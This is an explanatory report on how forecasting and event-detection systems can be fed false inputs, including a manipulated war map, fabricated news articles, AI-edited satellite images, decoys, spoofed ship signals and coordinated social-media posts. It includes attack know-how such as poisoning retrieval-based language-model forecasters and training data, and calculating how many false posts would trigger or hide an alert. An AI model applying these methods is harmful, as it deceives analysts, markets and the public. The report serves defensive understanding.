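# Poisoned inputs to forecasting and event-detection systems: false satellite imagery and manufactured online signals

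## What these systems read and where a false input can enter

Analysts, companies and traders use automated systems that read news articles, social-media posts and satellite images to detect events and forecast what will follow. Event detection means inferring from this data that something has happened, such as an explosion, a protest or a troop movement. Much of the data comes from places where anyone can publish, or from instruments and suppliers that outsiders can influence. An adversary with no access to the system can therefore still change its output by placing false or misleading material, called a poisoned input, where the system will read it.

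### From a map edit to a payout

In November 2025 a false entry on a map of the war in Ukraine apparently settled a bet. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, publishes the map, and its staff update it through the day as reports arrive. Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, used the map to decide whether Russia had captured the town of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month. According to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, the map showed the town under Russian control just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, the bet resolved, and another edit then removed the advance. Bettors had bet $1.3 million, and some stood to gain as much as 33,000%, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*.

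In a statement two days later, ISW (2025) acknowledged an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" but dated it to the night of 15–16 November, Washington time. This conflicts with the earlier report, because 10:48 UTC is early morning on 15 November in Washington. ISW then removed one researcher's name from its website. Responsible Statecraft, citing one unnamed source, reported that ISW had fired him, but ISW did not confirm this. The claim that the edit served the bet is an inference from its timing.

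A person and a program probably both acted on the false entry. According to Polymarket's documentation, every market names the source that will decide it, and anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond. Polymarket's *How Do Markets Resolve?* gives others two hours to challenge the proposal. If nobody does, the software accepts it automatically, and no later challenge is possible. A sister market with a deadline of 30 November counted red shading across the whole municipality on ISW's map as capture, according to the rules in Struct's *Will Russia capture all of Myrnohrad by November 30*. If the earlier market worked the same way, someone read the map and proposed an outcome, and the software accepted it. Correcting the map the next morning could not undo the payout.

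Raw data leads to action in five stages. Collection gathers articles, posts, images and instrument readings. Extraction turns each item into a structured claim about who did what, where and when. Fusion combines reports from several sources into one estimate. The fourth stage is a forecast or an alert, and the fifth is a decision by a person or a program. ISW's analysts do the first three when they gather reports, interpret them and draw a front line. The proposal that Myrnohrad had fallen served as the alert, and the payout was the decision. The false entry was added directly to the finished map, so it bypassed whatever checks the analysts apply to incoming reports.

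Most poisoned inputs enter at collection, and many never get past it. An archived article that never turns up in a search, for example, has no effect on a forecast. Exposure is the share of runs in which a planted item reaches the material the system reasons from.

### Four kinds of system

**Event databases** turn news into rows of data, one for each reported event. GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone, draws on broadcast, print and web news in more than 100 languages. Software classifies the events under the CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations) scheme and records the people, organisations and places involved. The GDELT Project updates its live datasets every 15 minutes.

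The range of sources is wide. El Ouadi and Beskow (2026), in *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT*, counted 96.4 million GDELT articles from 63,325 web domains in the first half of 2023. They compared these with 103.9 million articles from 27,032 domains in the news archive of Common Crawl, a foundation that copies large parts of the web for public use. Only 4,626 domains appeared in both collections, so a planted article may enter one and miss the other. Common Crawl's archive also contained many pages with little or no news, including more than 92,000 from the shoe company Nike and nearly 20,000 from Reddit, a forum where anyone can post.

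Forecasters often have to clean event data before using it. *Forecasting Change in Conflict Fatalities with Dynamic Elastic Net* (2022) describes a model that used 100 data series from GDELT, covering 20 categories of event, each weighted in five ways. One of the weights was the Goldstein scale, which runs from -10 to +10 and measures how far a type of event tends to generate conflict. An event can appear in GDELT several times because several outlets may cover it. If duplicates are not removed, ten copies of a false story could be counted as ten clashes. The forecasters kept each event only once, and only if it occurred in the lead paragraph of a document.

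GDELT Cloud, a separate service, reads GDELT's stream of articles, codes the events afresh every hour and sends alerts by email or directly to other software. GDELT Cloud's *Methodology* (2026) gives a median delay of 38 minutes between an article's arrival and the finished event record, as measured by the company over the week to 21 July 2026. The company says that it "does not directly observe world events". GDELT Cloud (2026) listed events coded on 29 and 30 November 2026, so the service was running then. One version of its geopolitical risk index weights each story by the number of articles that cover it, so extra articles can raise the index without any extra event.

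ACLED, a database of political violence and demonstrations, also produces rows of events, but people do the coding. According to ACLED's codebook, trained researchers read sources in over 75 languages and publish weekly after several rounds of internal review. Each record gives the date, actors, coordinates, sources and reported deaths. A false report becomes data only if a researcher accepts it, but this process takes days, while GDELT takes minutes. When reports of deaths conflict, ACLED records the most conservative estimate. This protects the count against inflated claims, though in principle a false low figure could pull it down.

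**Social-media detectors** read a stream of posts, with their times, accounts and sometimes locations, and issue an alert when something seems to be happening in a particular place. The simplest ones count the posts from a city in the last few minutes that mention, say, an explosion, and issue an alert when the count exceeds the usual number by a set threshold. A hundred posts from one operator raise the count as much as a hundred from witnesses, unless the detector can tell them apart.

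**Change detection on satellite images** compares two or more pictures of the same place taken on different dates. The software aligns them and marks what differs, such as a new building, a crater or a row of vehicles. The comparison also depends on which images the supplier releases. During the war between the United States, Israel and Iran in March 2026, the operator Planet Labs lengthened its delay on high-resolution images of the region from four days to two weeks. Its competitor Vantor blocked images of US and allied bases, as The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reported. Such restrictions leave outsiders with fewer genuine images to compare with a false one.

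**Retrieval-augmented forecasters** are language models that search for news about a question, read what they find and return a forecast. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, who tested what fabricated articles do to such systems, set out a pipeline that they consider representative of those in use:

1. The system receives a yes-or-no question, some background and a date, and writes search queries.
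2. It retrieves the best-matching articles from before that date. In their experiments it took the top 20.
3. The language model rates each article for relevance, on a scale of 1 to 6, and keeps the highest.
4. It summarises what remains.
5. It produces several forecasts (five in this case) and reports the median as a probability between 0 and 1.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1), averaged over questions. Lower is better, and a forecast of 0.8 for something that does not happen scores 0.64. Lu and Zhang built their forecasters on small open models for research. They also describe software agents that use the same kinds of news feed to trade or give advice on prediction markets, where a shifted probability can lead directly to a purchase.

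### Poisoning at running time and in training

In all these examples the system reads the false material while it is running. Poisoning of training data happens earlier, when an attacker plants false examples in the material from which developers fit a model. Nothing changes until the next round of training, but the effect can then outlast the planted page, whereas a forecaster stops retrieving an article once someone deletes it from the archive. The same article can do both kinds of damage. El Ouadi and Beskow note that Common Crawl supplied 82% of the raw tokens (pieces of text) used to train GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, and Lu and Zhang's forecasters searched articles taken from Common Crawl's news archive. A false event can also affect a statistical model of conflict in both ways. It distorts this month's forecast when the model reads it as current data, and it distorts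 the model's weights if researchers later refit the model on a record that still contains it.

### What access an attacker needs

The easiest way to introduce a false input is to publish it on the open web. The attacker in Lu and Zhang's experiments can only publish articles where a crawler will pick them up, on a private website, a content farm or a platform for user posts. This attacker knows which forecasting question to target but cannot observe the search tool, the model or the user's queries. Lu and Zhang argue that this is realistic because crawlers collect from tens of thousands of domains without vetting them. That is broadly true of the open archives, but some services do screen their sources. GDELT Cloud, for instance, excludes material from blocked sites when it collects directly from Arabic and Chinese sources.

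A false story may also pass through other outlets before any crawler finds it. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (Meier, 2025), a report for the Swiss defence agency armasuisse, calls this information laundering. Its example is a Soviet operation that planted a story in an Indian newspaper in 1983 claiming that a US Army laboratory had created AIDS. The story spread to newspapers in Africa and South America, and in 1987 a CBS broadcast referred to it. People passed it on at every step. Images can take a similar route. In 2026 an Iranian photographer admitted feeding unlabelled pictures from a Revolutionary Guards platform into the supply of news photographs. The Decoder reported that Der Spiegel later removed several very likely AI-generated images that had arrived through two photo agencies. Here too, editors rather than an algorithm had accepted the pictures.

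An attacker can run coordinated accounts that look like many independent people, or a single account that poses as a trusted source. The Straits Times' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* describes impostors posing as open-source investigators, the people who check wartime claims against public images. The same article covers a picture that the Tehran Times, a state-aligned Iranian newspaper, posted as proof that a US radar in Qatar was "completely destroyed". Researchers traced it to a 2025 Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain, which someone had altered with AI. Genuine satellite imagery from Planet did show damage to the US system, according to Hindustan Times' *AI-modified satellite images spark new wave of misinformation online*. The claim was therefore partly true, and checking it alone would not have exposed the false picture. The picture misled people on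 social media, and neither article reports an algorithm that acted on it.

Someone with access to a site can alter what a satellite photographs by using decoys, camouflage or scattered debris. The resulting image is authentic, so checking the file for tampering will not reveal the deception.

Tampering with a sensor also puts false readings into a genuine record. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) describes two sudden jumps to 22 °C, on 6 and 15 April 2026, at the Charles de Gaulle airport station that measures the daily temperature for Paris. Each time, a Polymarket user had bet on that reading. One bettor made a profit of $21,398 on a $119 stake, and no other station in the area recorded the second spike, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket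 bet* (2026). The national weather service complained to the police of tampering, but the cause remained unconfirmed. The station logged the readings automatically and the bets paid out. Neither report says whether a person proposed the outcome or checked the readings before the payout. Polymarket has since switched to a sensor at Le Bourget, but each bet still depends on one instrument.

The last position is inside a data supplier, whose reputation makes a false entry more credible. The ISW edit is one example. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, found what seems to be another on the Russian service Yandex Maps, where copied squares of fake trees covered a military facility near St Petersburg. The repeated patches were conspicuous, and imagery from other providers showed the buildings underneath. People examined the images in this case, but software that read only the Yandex tiles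 would have had no other imagery to compare them with.

### What the attacker wants

Some attackers, such as a trader who needs a probability to rise, want to push the output in one direction. A small push can be hard to notice. When GDELT Cloud codes the same event twice, the two magnitude scores differ by about 0.36 on a 0-to-10 scale, so a shift of that size looks like ordinary variation.

Other attackers want to hide a real event. They can remove the evidence, as with the fake trees, or make the event look normal. GDELT Cloud freezes its baseline because, if an index compares a country with its own recent past, a long war becomes the normal level and stops standing out. If a detector's baseline moves, steady false reports of clashes could presumably raise it in the same way and hide a real clash.

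An attacker can instead create a false alarm, which is easiest where news is scarce. In GDELT Cloud's index, a country whose normal level is based on a single event would show a reading of eleven times normal, so the company withholds readings when it has too little data. An attacker may also want to make the output unusable. Meier expects armed forces to face masses of AI-generated images meant to sow confusion. These images could lead analysts to give up on the source even if they persuaded no one of a particular falsehood.

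The table lists the aims that each kind of access serves most directly. These pairings are judgements based on how the systems work, and an attacker can combine several kinds of access.

| Access | Where the false input enters | Aims it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing on the open web | Collection | Push the output one way; false alarms; unusable output | Fabricated articles in Lu and Zhang's experiments |
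| Running accounts | Collection | False alarms; unusable output | Impostor investigators during the Iran war |
| Altering the scene on the ground | Before collection | Hide a real event; false alarms | Decoys and camouflage |
| Interfering with a sensor | At the point of measurement | Push the output one way; hide a real event | Paris temperature spikes (suspected) |
| Working inside a data supplier | After collection, in the supplier's product | Push the output one way; hide a real event | ISW map edit; fake trees on Yandex Maps |

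## How false satellite evidence is made

An adversary can make false satellite evidence in five main ways. The simplest is to attach a false place or date to a real image. The second is to copy and paste parts of a picture with an image editor. The third and fourth use a generative model, which is software that produces new images from patterns it has learned, to redraw part of a real image or create a whole scene. The fifth is to make the satellite capture a misleading image, either by changing what is on the ground or by disturbing the sensor.

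### Real images with false labels

Every satellite image comes with a place and a date, either inside the file or in a caption. Changing either takes no skill and leaves every pixel genuine. The University of Washington's *A growing problem of deepfake geography* (2021) gives the example of a picture of India covered in coloured lights, which people shared as a view from space of Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights. The picture combined several years of night-time satellite data, and the colours marked when each area first lit up.

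The same trick works with images taken on the ground. Summers (2026), in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, traced a video of a supposed Iranian attack on a CIA building in Dubai to a 2015 fire in a block of flats in Sharjah. People had shared both the picture and the video, and others had checked them.

A false label could mislead software more easily than it misleads an expert. If someone relabelled an old image of a full airfield as this week's, an analyst who knows the airfield might notice that a hangar is missing. A change-detection program typically takes the place and date from the file and compares only the pixels, so it would report aircraft that had left years ago.

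### Cutting, copying and pasting

An editor can hide an object by copying part of the surrounding land over it. The fake trees that Strick examined on Yandex Maps, for example, cover a missile position near Kronstadt, a base of Russia's Baltic Fleet. The site had held Bastion anti-ship missiles, radars and signals-intelligence equipment, according to The Insider's *Russian tech giant Yandex puts fake forest over satellite image*. Marko Eklund, a former Finnish military intelligence officer, identified launchers and radars there in a Google Earth image from July 2022.

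Meduza's *Yandex digitally added forest to maps to hide Russian military sites* (2026) noted that Yandex had previously blurred such places. A blur shows that something is hidden, and journalists from several northern European countries counted 119 blurred sites in western Russia. Copied forest removes that clue, and a program that classifies land cover would probably label the missile position as woodland.

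The trees may have been added to the Yandex image after the missile batteries were gone. Google, Apple and Microsoft show the batteries in images from before April 2026 but not in more recent ones, and the Finnish broadcaster Yle, which broke the story in August, suggested the army had moved them. The Yandex image has no date, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s most-used map app is erasing a Baltic missile site*, so nobody outside the company can say which happened first. Eklund considered the edit useless against Ukraine and Western intelligence agencies, which have their own satellites. He thought it probably reflected an administrative ban on showing certain sites. In 2024, a Russian court ordered Yandex to hide an oil refinery at Ryazan after Ukrainian drone attacks. Yandex did not answer Yle's questions about where the edited image came from.

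Other suppliers have done the same. Strick found copied forest over a military area in Seoul on the South Korean service Naver Maps. Customers who pay for images may also receive altered ones. In 2013 Hans Kristensen, a nuclear-weapons researcher, reported that he had bought an aerial picture of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands in which trees, fields and invented roads replaced a weapons storage area. An old Dutch law requires companies to obscure military sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Widespread Blurring of Satellite Images Reveals Secret Facilities*. People found all these edits by looking at the images, and none of the accounts mentions an algorithm that acted on the altered images.

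Forgers can also add damage to an image by copying parts of it. During the Iran war of March 2026, an account on X used the name and stolen logos of MizarVision, a real geospatial intelligence company in Shanghai. It posted a supposed satellite image, in black and white, of explosions at the Ras Laffan refinery in Qatar. DW's *Fact check* (2026) found that the smoke plumes repeated across the picture and that all the explosions were at nearly the same stage, which suggested that someone had cloned them. The oil tanks underneath matched the real site on Google Earth.

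The account had clearer signs of fakery than the picture. It dated only from January and listed its location as "Chinatown, Portland". MizarVision publishes only on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat, and it had warned in February that any account using its name on X was an impostor. The account later disappeared from X. A program that collects from a list of trusted companies could accept such an account, as some people did, if it matched the name and logo without checking which platforms the company uses.

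Such edits have a long history. In 2014 Russian state television broadcast a fabricated image of a fighter jet firing at Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, and analysts quickly exposed it. A doctored picture of damage to India's Adampur air base had 770,000 views during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Manual editing continues alongside AI generation. Brady Africk, an open-source researcher, told The Straits Times that some of the fakes from the Iran war looked like manual edits, with signs of damage added to an undamaged scene.

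### From CycleGAN to diffusion models

Generative models remove most of the manual work. Zhao, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) made an early set of generated satellite images for *Deep fake geography* because they wanted to study detection and found no public examples. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network, the generator, produces images and another, the discriminator, classifies images as real or generated. The two are trained against each other, and the generator improves until the discriminator can no longer reliably tell its images from real ones.

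An ordinary GAN that translates one kind of image into another needs matched pairs, such as a photograph and a drawing of the same street. CycleGAN, the version that Zhao and colleagues chose, can learn from two unmatched collections, as *Geo-DefakeHop* (2021) explains. It does this by learning the translation in both directions. The procedure had four steps:

1. The researchers collected street maps and satellite images of Seattle and Beijing.
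2. They trained one generator, G, to turn a street map into a satellite image and another, F, to turn a satellite image back into a street map. Each generator had its own discriminator.
3. They gave the trained model a street map of Tacoma, a city near Seattle.
4. The model filled in Tacoma's streets with the look of the city it had learned.

The return journey prevents the model from producing a convincing picture of the wrong streets. If x is a map and y is a satellite image, training tries to reduce the cycle loss:

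‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + ‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. A map converted to a satellite image and back should match the original, and so should a satellite image converted to a map and back. The full objective adds this loss, multiplied by a weight β, to the two adversarial losses, which measure how well each generator fools its discriminator. A higher β makes the model follow the layout more closely.

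The fake images kept Tacoma's road network and the positions of its buildings. The Seattle version showed low buildings and greenery, while the Beijing version showed taller buildings that cast dark shadows. According to the University of Washington, a casual viewer might blame the odd colours and shadows on poor image quality. The method was limited as a weapon because it changed the look of a whole neighbourhood and gave users no direct way to add a crater at a particular address.

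Diffusion models, which most current image generators use, make such requests easy. Training starts with a real image, x₀, and adds random noise, ε. After step t the image is:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

aₜ falls from almost 1, when the picture is clear, to almost 0, when only noise remains. A neural network receives the noisy image, the step number and a condition, such as a caption, and estimates the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step until an image appears.

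The condition determines what the picture shows, and there are three common types:

- **Text.** The model receives a description, such as "an airport beside a river", and removes noise in a way that fits those words.
- **A map or outline.** The model also receives a drawing of the roads or buildings, so that these features appear in the right positions.
- **A mask.** The user marks the part of a real image that should change. In one common method, the software restores the real picture outside the mask at every step, with the matching amount of noise. The model therefore invents only the marked area, and blends it into its surroundings.

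Researchers have built image generators specifically for overhead images. CRS-Diff, which Tang and colleagues published in 2024, takes both text and images as input. *GDD* (2026), which presents a dataset for testing whether software can detect and locate alterations in satellite images, cites CRS-Diff. Zhao said that simulated images could also be used to show urban growth or fill gaps in the historical record, if they are clearly labeled.

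### The Tehran Times image

The Tehran Times showed a supposedly destroyed US radar in a "before" and "after" pair that combined a real image, a false location and what appears to be AI editing. Summers identified the claimed site as Al Udeid Air Base, outside Doha, Qatar, but the buildings shown belonged to the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet in Manama, Bahrain.

DW matched the "before" picture to a genuine Google Earth image dated 10 February 2025, down to the positions of the vehicles. The Straits Times also reported that a row of cars stood in identical positions in the authentic and altered pictures. This would be very unlikely in two photographs taken a year apart, with an attack in between.

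The "after" picture had other signs of being fake. Buildings had changed shape, and extra structures appeared at the top and bottom. According to an analysis by the detection tool ImageWhisperer, the debris repeated itself and the destruction did not fit the structure of such radars. Summers also used a Google tool that found a hidden watermark, which indicated that Google's AI had generated at least part of the image.

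The false picture was still close to the truth in several ways. Good Morning America reported that Planet Labs images showed the first day of Iranian strikes had destroyed several large buildings and two satellite communications terminals at the Bahrain base. Genuine images also showed damage to the white dome visible in the Tehran Times pair, although the details differed from the fake. Al Udeid, the claimed location, had also come under attack. The Jerusalem Post later described a damage review that listed satellite communications sites there among the targets hit.

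Radars elsewhere in the region had also been damaged. In *US and allied radar sites in the Middle East struck*, Beaule, Charalambous and Inal (2026) counted at least 10 strikes on such sites by 18 March, though they could not verify the full extent of the damage.

This mixture of true and false could mislead a system that combines reports. The system might count the picture as extra confirmation of real strikes and record a destroyed radar at Al Udeid. If the picture were later identified as false, the system might discount genuine reports from the same day. Change-detection software would probably register the false damage as real change, because the two pictures came from one original and would align almost perfectly. These are inferences from how such systems work. The post had more than 950,000 views.

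### Google Earth's image generator

On 30 July 2026 Google added this kind of editing to Google Earth. In *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, Horowitz (2026) presented it as a way to picture ancient Pompeii, plan a garden or show a client a building that did not exist yet. The tool used Nano Banana 2, Google's image generator. According to Google's *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, it captured the user's current map view as the base image, and the user then described the change in words and could refine the result.

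Researchers tested it within hours. Henk van Ess, an online investigations specialist, asked it for images of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran and a hospital with a bomb crater in Gaza. "Nothing was refused," he told NPR (*Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, 2026). NPR's own journalists made images of a fire on Iran's Kharg Island and a flood around the US Capitol. Matt Korda, of the Federation of American Scientists, generated an image of a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one.

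Jake Godin of Bellingcat, an investigative group, thought the tool would increase the number of fakes because it combined several steps into one. He also expected governments to dismiss genuine satellite images as AI-generated. Korda, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), warned that a government that had bombed a school could cast doubt on the real evidence by publishing a generated image showing suspicious tunnels beneath the building. Van Ess objected to putting the tool in Google Earth, which investigators use to check whether other images are genuine.

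Google first responded that every picture carried a hidden watermark and that it blocked harmful topics, according to Engadget's *Google rolls back the needless AI generation tools* (2026). Korda replied that few people would check for a watermark before sharing a dramatic picture. Van Ess's tests cast doubt on the claim about blocked topics. On 31 July, one day after the launch, Google withdrew the feature. It acknowledged that some users had shared images that appeared to break its rules, but stressed that generated pictures had never been visible to other people in the main Google Earth view.

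The tool did not alter Google's map, so a program that read the map directly would have received the same images as before. A false picture could reach a program only if someone saved it and published it elsewhere.

Google said the feature would return with stronger safeguards, according to PetaPixel's *Google Earth Pulls AI Image Generator After Users Created Misleading Images* (2026). There appear to be no reports that it has returned. The withdrawal removed a convenient tool, but others remain widely available. As The Decoder's *Google handed users the easiest possible tool for fake satellite imagery* pointed out, anyone can take a screenshot of Google Earth and alter it with another AI tool or Photoshop. The Tehran Times picture appeared five months before the feature existed.

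Google has since released a newer version of the underlying model, Nano Banana 2.1, which lets users change a masked area without redrawing the rest of the scene, according to 24 Kanal's Ukrainian news report *Новое поколение Nano Banana устраняет самую большую проблему*. This could remove one of the clues in the Tehran Times case, the extra buildings at the edges of the picture.

### Generating a whole scene

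A model can also produce an overhead image of a place that does not exist. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) describes convincing scenes made with StyleGAN2, a later type of GAN, and Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that accepts text. The study's collection of about 134,000 real and generated satellite images gives some idea of how many researchers can already assemble.

Invented scenes work poorly as false evidence about well-known places, because anyone with another image can compare the roads and buildings. They work better for remote locations, or for claims so vague that nobody knows which image to compare. Large numbers of invented scenes could also contaminate training data, since training a model to recognise airfields may not involve checking whether each airfield exists.

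During the Iran war, a supposed satellite image spread on Instagram, Threads and X. It appeared to show an Israeli or American strike on the painted outline of an aircraft. According to the story, Iran had moved its real planes elsewhere. The coordinates printed on the image were gibberish, and journalists at the news agency AFP found Google's hidden watermark in it. Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* also rejected the later claim that Iran had confirmed the trick.

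Independent imagery, when it exists, is still a strong way to expose fakes. After militants attacked the airport in Niamey, Niger, pictures appeared online showing the main civilian terminal on fire. The satellite company Vantor compared them with its own images, which helped confirm that the pictures were fake and almost certainly AI-generated.

### Deceiving the satellite itself

Armies build decoy vehicles and aircraft from wood, metal or inflatable fabric, and sometimes add a heat source to deceive infrared sensors. Camouflage nets break up outlines and hide shadows. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so armies can also move equipment between passes.

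These methods were developed to deceive human analysts, but they can also cause a vehicle-counting program to include convincing inflatable tanks and miss well-hidden real ones. Change-detection software has another weakness because it reacts to differences between images. A crew could trigger it by moving decoys around an empty field, or hide a real arrival by putting a vehicle exactly where a decoy had stood.

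**Adversarial patterns** are designed to fool the detection software. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds, gives the box a confidence score, and ignores the object if the score is below a set threshold. Researchers can use a computer to search for a pattern that lowers this score when it is printed on a sheet and placed on a car's roof, though a person would still see the car.

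In 2022 Andrew Du and colleagues placed printed patterns on or near real cars outdoors, which significantly reduced a detector's ability to find the cars in overhead images. This is stronger evidence than a digital simulation because the patterns had to work after printing and in natural light. Fooling a detector that uses satellite images is harder because of the distance. At 30 centimetres per pixel, among the sharpest resolutions in commercial satellite imagery, a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers only 15 by 6 pixels, so most of the fine detail in a pattern disappears. Clouds, haze and changing seasons also alter the pattern's appearance.

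**Radar interference** affects satellites that build images from the echoes of their own microwave pulses, which lets them work at night and through cloud. A transmitter on the ground that uses the same frequencies can add bright stripes that hide what lies beneath them. This can happen by accident. Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites operate at about 5.4 gigahertz, and some military radars in the same band leave stripes on their images. Analysts have used those stripes to locate the radars.

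A more ambitious attacker could try to insert an object. The satellite calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, and the pulse travels out and back, so a false echo that arrives one microsecond late appears about 150 metres further away. To create a convincing ship or vehicle, the attacker would also have to imitate how its echoes change as the satellite moves overhead, which makes this far harder than adding noise.

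**False ship positions** can change how a system interprets a satellite image without altering the image itself. Large ships broadcast their identity, position and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). AIS exists to prevent collisions, and its basic messages contain no proof of who sent them. Analysts often match these positions with satellite images. A ship that appears in an image but sends no signal may be hiding, and a signal may be false if the image shows no ship at that position.

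In June 2021, AIS data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while live webcams showed both ships in port at Odesa. Ship-tracking software had accepted the false positions and displayed them on a public map before people found the contradiction. False AIS data could also support a false image. If someone pasted a warship into a picture and broadcast a matching signal, a program that requires both kinds of evidence would appear to have them.

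### What has reached automated systems

The false AIS positions are the clearest documented case here of a program accepting false material outside an experiment. Tracking sites plot huge numbers of messages without anyone checking each one first. The known effect was a false track on a map, and there is no public evidence that it triggered a military alert.

Software also handles the altered Yandex image, because the map service sends it to anyone who opens that area. However, the reports describe people who inspected the map and do not identify any program that analysed the image and missed the site. According to PetaPixel, the BBC found in a test that it could trick Google's Gemini into calling generated fakes of Google Earth pictures real, but Gemini was answering a user's question, not monitoring events. The printed patterns of Du and colleagues deceived detection software, but only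 in an experiment.

The documented audience for edited and generated pictures of war damage is human. People shared the Tehran Times, Ras Laffan and Adampur images, but none of the fact-checks reports that they triggered an automated alert. Concern about altered satellite images predates these cases. According to Zhao and colleagues, the automation lead at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had said by 2019 that people were using AI to alter satellite images for malicious purposes. Zhao and colleagues could not safely obtain any of those images.

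Experts also disagree about the likely harm. Korda does not expect fake images alone to start wars or influence targeting, and worries more about panic and confusion. Africk told The Straits Times that they could affect financial markets if people acted on them without checking. The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because an army or trading firm whose software had accepted a fake would have little reason to announce it.

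## How social-media signals are manufactured and what event detectors do with them

An edited satellite image has to look real, but a social-media detector mostly counts short reports, so a few false posts can trigger an alert if they arrive together. One post may be enough if it comes from an account that people and programs rely on.

### From posts to an alert

In 2010 Sakaki, Okazaki and Matsuo, in *Earthquake Shakes Twitter Users*, described Toretter, a system that emailed its users when Twitter posts suggested an earthquake in Japan. It worked in five steps:

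1. **Keyword filter.** Every three seconds the program searched Twitter for posts that contained the words "earthquake" or "shaking".
2. **Classifier.** A second program, trained on labelled examples, separated live reports such as "Now it is shaking" from posts about an earthquake conference or yesterday's tremor.
3. **Confidence score.** The system used the number of accepted posts to estimate the probability that an earthquake had occurred, and went ahead if this was above 0.95.
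4. **Location.** It took the GPS position of each post or, failing that, the home town in the user's profile, and estimated the centre of the earthquake from all of them together.
5. **Alert.** It emailed everyone who had registered.

Over two months in 2009, Toretter detected 24 of the 25 earthquakes that most people indoors would have felt. Its emails usually went out within a minute, while the Japan Meteorological Agency took six minutes on average to broadcast an announcement. Toretter was less accurate about location, and its best method missed the true centre by about three degrees on average, or roughly 300 kilometres.

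The confidence score shows how little evidence the system needed. About 35% of the posts that the classifier accepted were not real reports. Sakaki and colleagues treated posts as independent, so the chance that n accepted posts were all wrong was 0.35ⁿ. In its simplest form, the score was:

1 − 0.35ⁿ

One post gives 0.65, two give 0.88 and three give 0.96, which is above the threshold. A real earthquake on 2 September 2009 came close to this minimum. It struck under the sea between two of Japan's main islands and drew only three posts in ten minutes, but Toretter sent its email 34 seconds after the shock.

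Sakaki and colleagues assumed independence because they found that users rarely posted about an earthquake or typhoon soon after someone they followed had done so. By contrast, news of a Nintendo game's release spread rapidly from user to user. The assumption is reasonable for honest people who all feel the ground move, but it fails if one person runs three accounts. The formula would still give 0.96, although the three posts would contain no more information than one. This follows from the published formula, but the researchers did not test such an attack.

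Toretter looked for one kind of event, chosen in advance by its designers. A more general detector usually also has to group posts that share words, links, places and times into clusters, so that one explosion produces one alert. It must then compare the size of each cluster with a baseline, the usual number of such posts from that place.

Some systems use other data besides social-media posts. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (2014) describes a system that had been forecasting protests and other unrest in ten Latin American countries since November 2012. Separate models analyzed tweets, news, blogs and economic indicators, and another program combined their warnings or suppressed some. According to *EMBERS at 4 years* (2016), the inputs also included food prices and currency rates, which a wave of false tweets would not change directly. EMBERS also kept an audit trail, so an analyst could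 look up the data behind a forecast. This would help analysts find planted posts afterwards, but it would not keep them out.

### How many false posts it takes

Suppose that a detector watches one city for posts about explosions, and that four such posts normally appear every ten minutes. If they arrive independently and at a steady average rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) is the square root of the mean. The standard deviation here is therefore 2. If the detector sounds an alarm at five standard deviations above the mean, the threshold is:

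4 + 5 × √4 = 14

In an ordinary ten minutes, ten extra posts are enough to cause a false alarm.

Raising the threshold would not help much. At ten standard deviations, the alarm would need 24 posts, so an attacker would have to add 20 instead of ten, and the detector would miss more small events. Lowering the threshold would cause too many accidental alarms. Even at 14 posts, chance alone would set off the alarm about once in 13,000 ten-minute periods, which is about once every three months for one city but 11 times a day for a detector that watches a thousand similar cities. Real posts also come in bigger bursts than the Poisson distribution predicts, because people repeat each other, so a working detector would probably need a threshold higher than 14.

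The same arithmetic shows how an attacker could hide an event. If a flood of false posts lifts the baseline to 100, the standard deviation becomes 10 and the new threshold is:

100 + 5 × √100 = 150

A real explosion that adds 40 posts brings the total to 140, and the detector misses it. With the original baseline, the same explosion would have brought the total to 44, about three times the threshold.

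Hiding an event takes far more posts than faking one. If the detector takes its baseline from the previous week, the attacker would have to add 96 posts to each of that week's 1,008 ten-minute periods, almost 97,000 in all, to raise the average from 4 to 100. The initial surge would also set off the alarm, giving the operator a chance to investigate before the baseline had moved.

### The hijacked Associated Press account

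An attacker who controls a trusted account may not need many posts. At 1:07 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a US news agency, to report falsely that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Barack Obama was injured. The message never appeared on the agency's news wire, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*. Even so, the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, briefly lost $136.5 billion in value, as *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* recounts.

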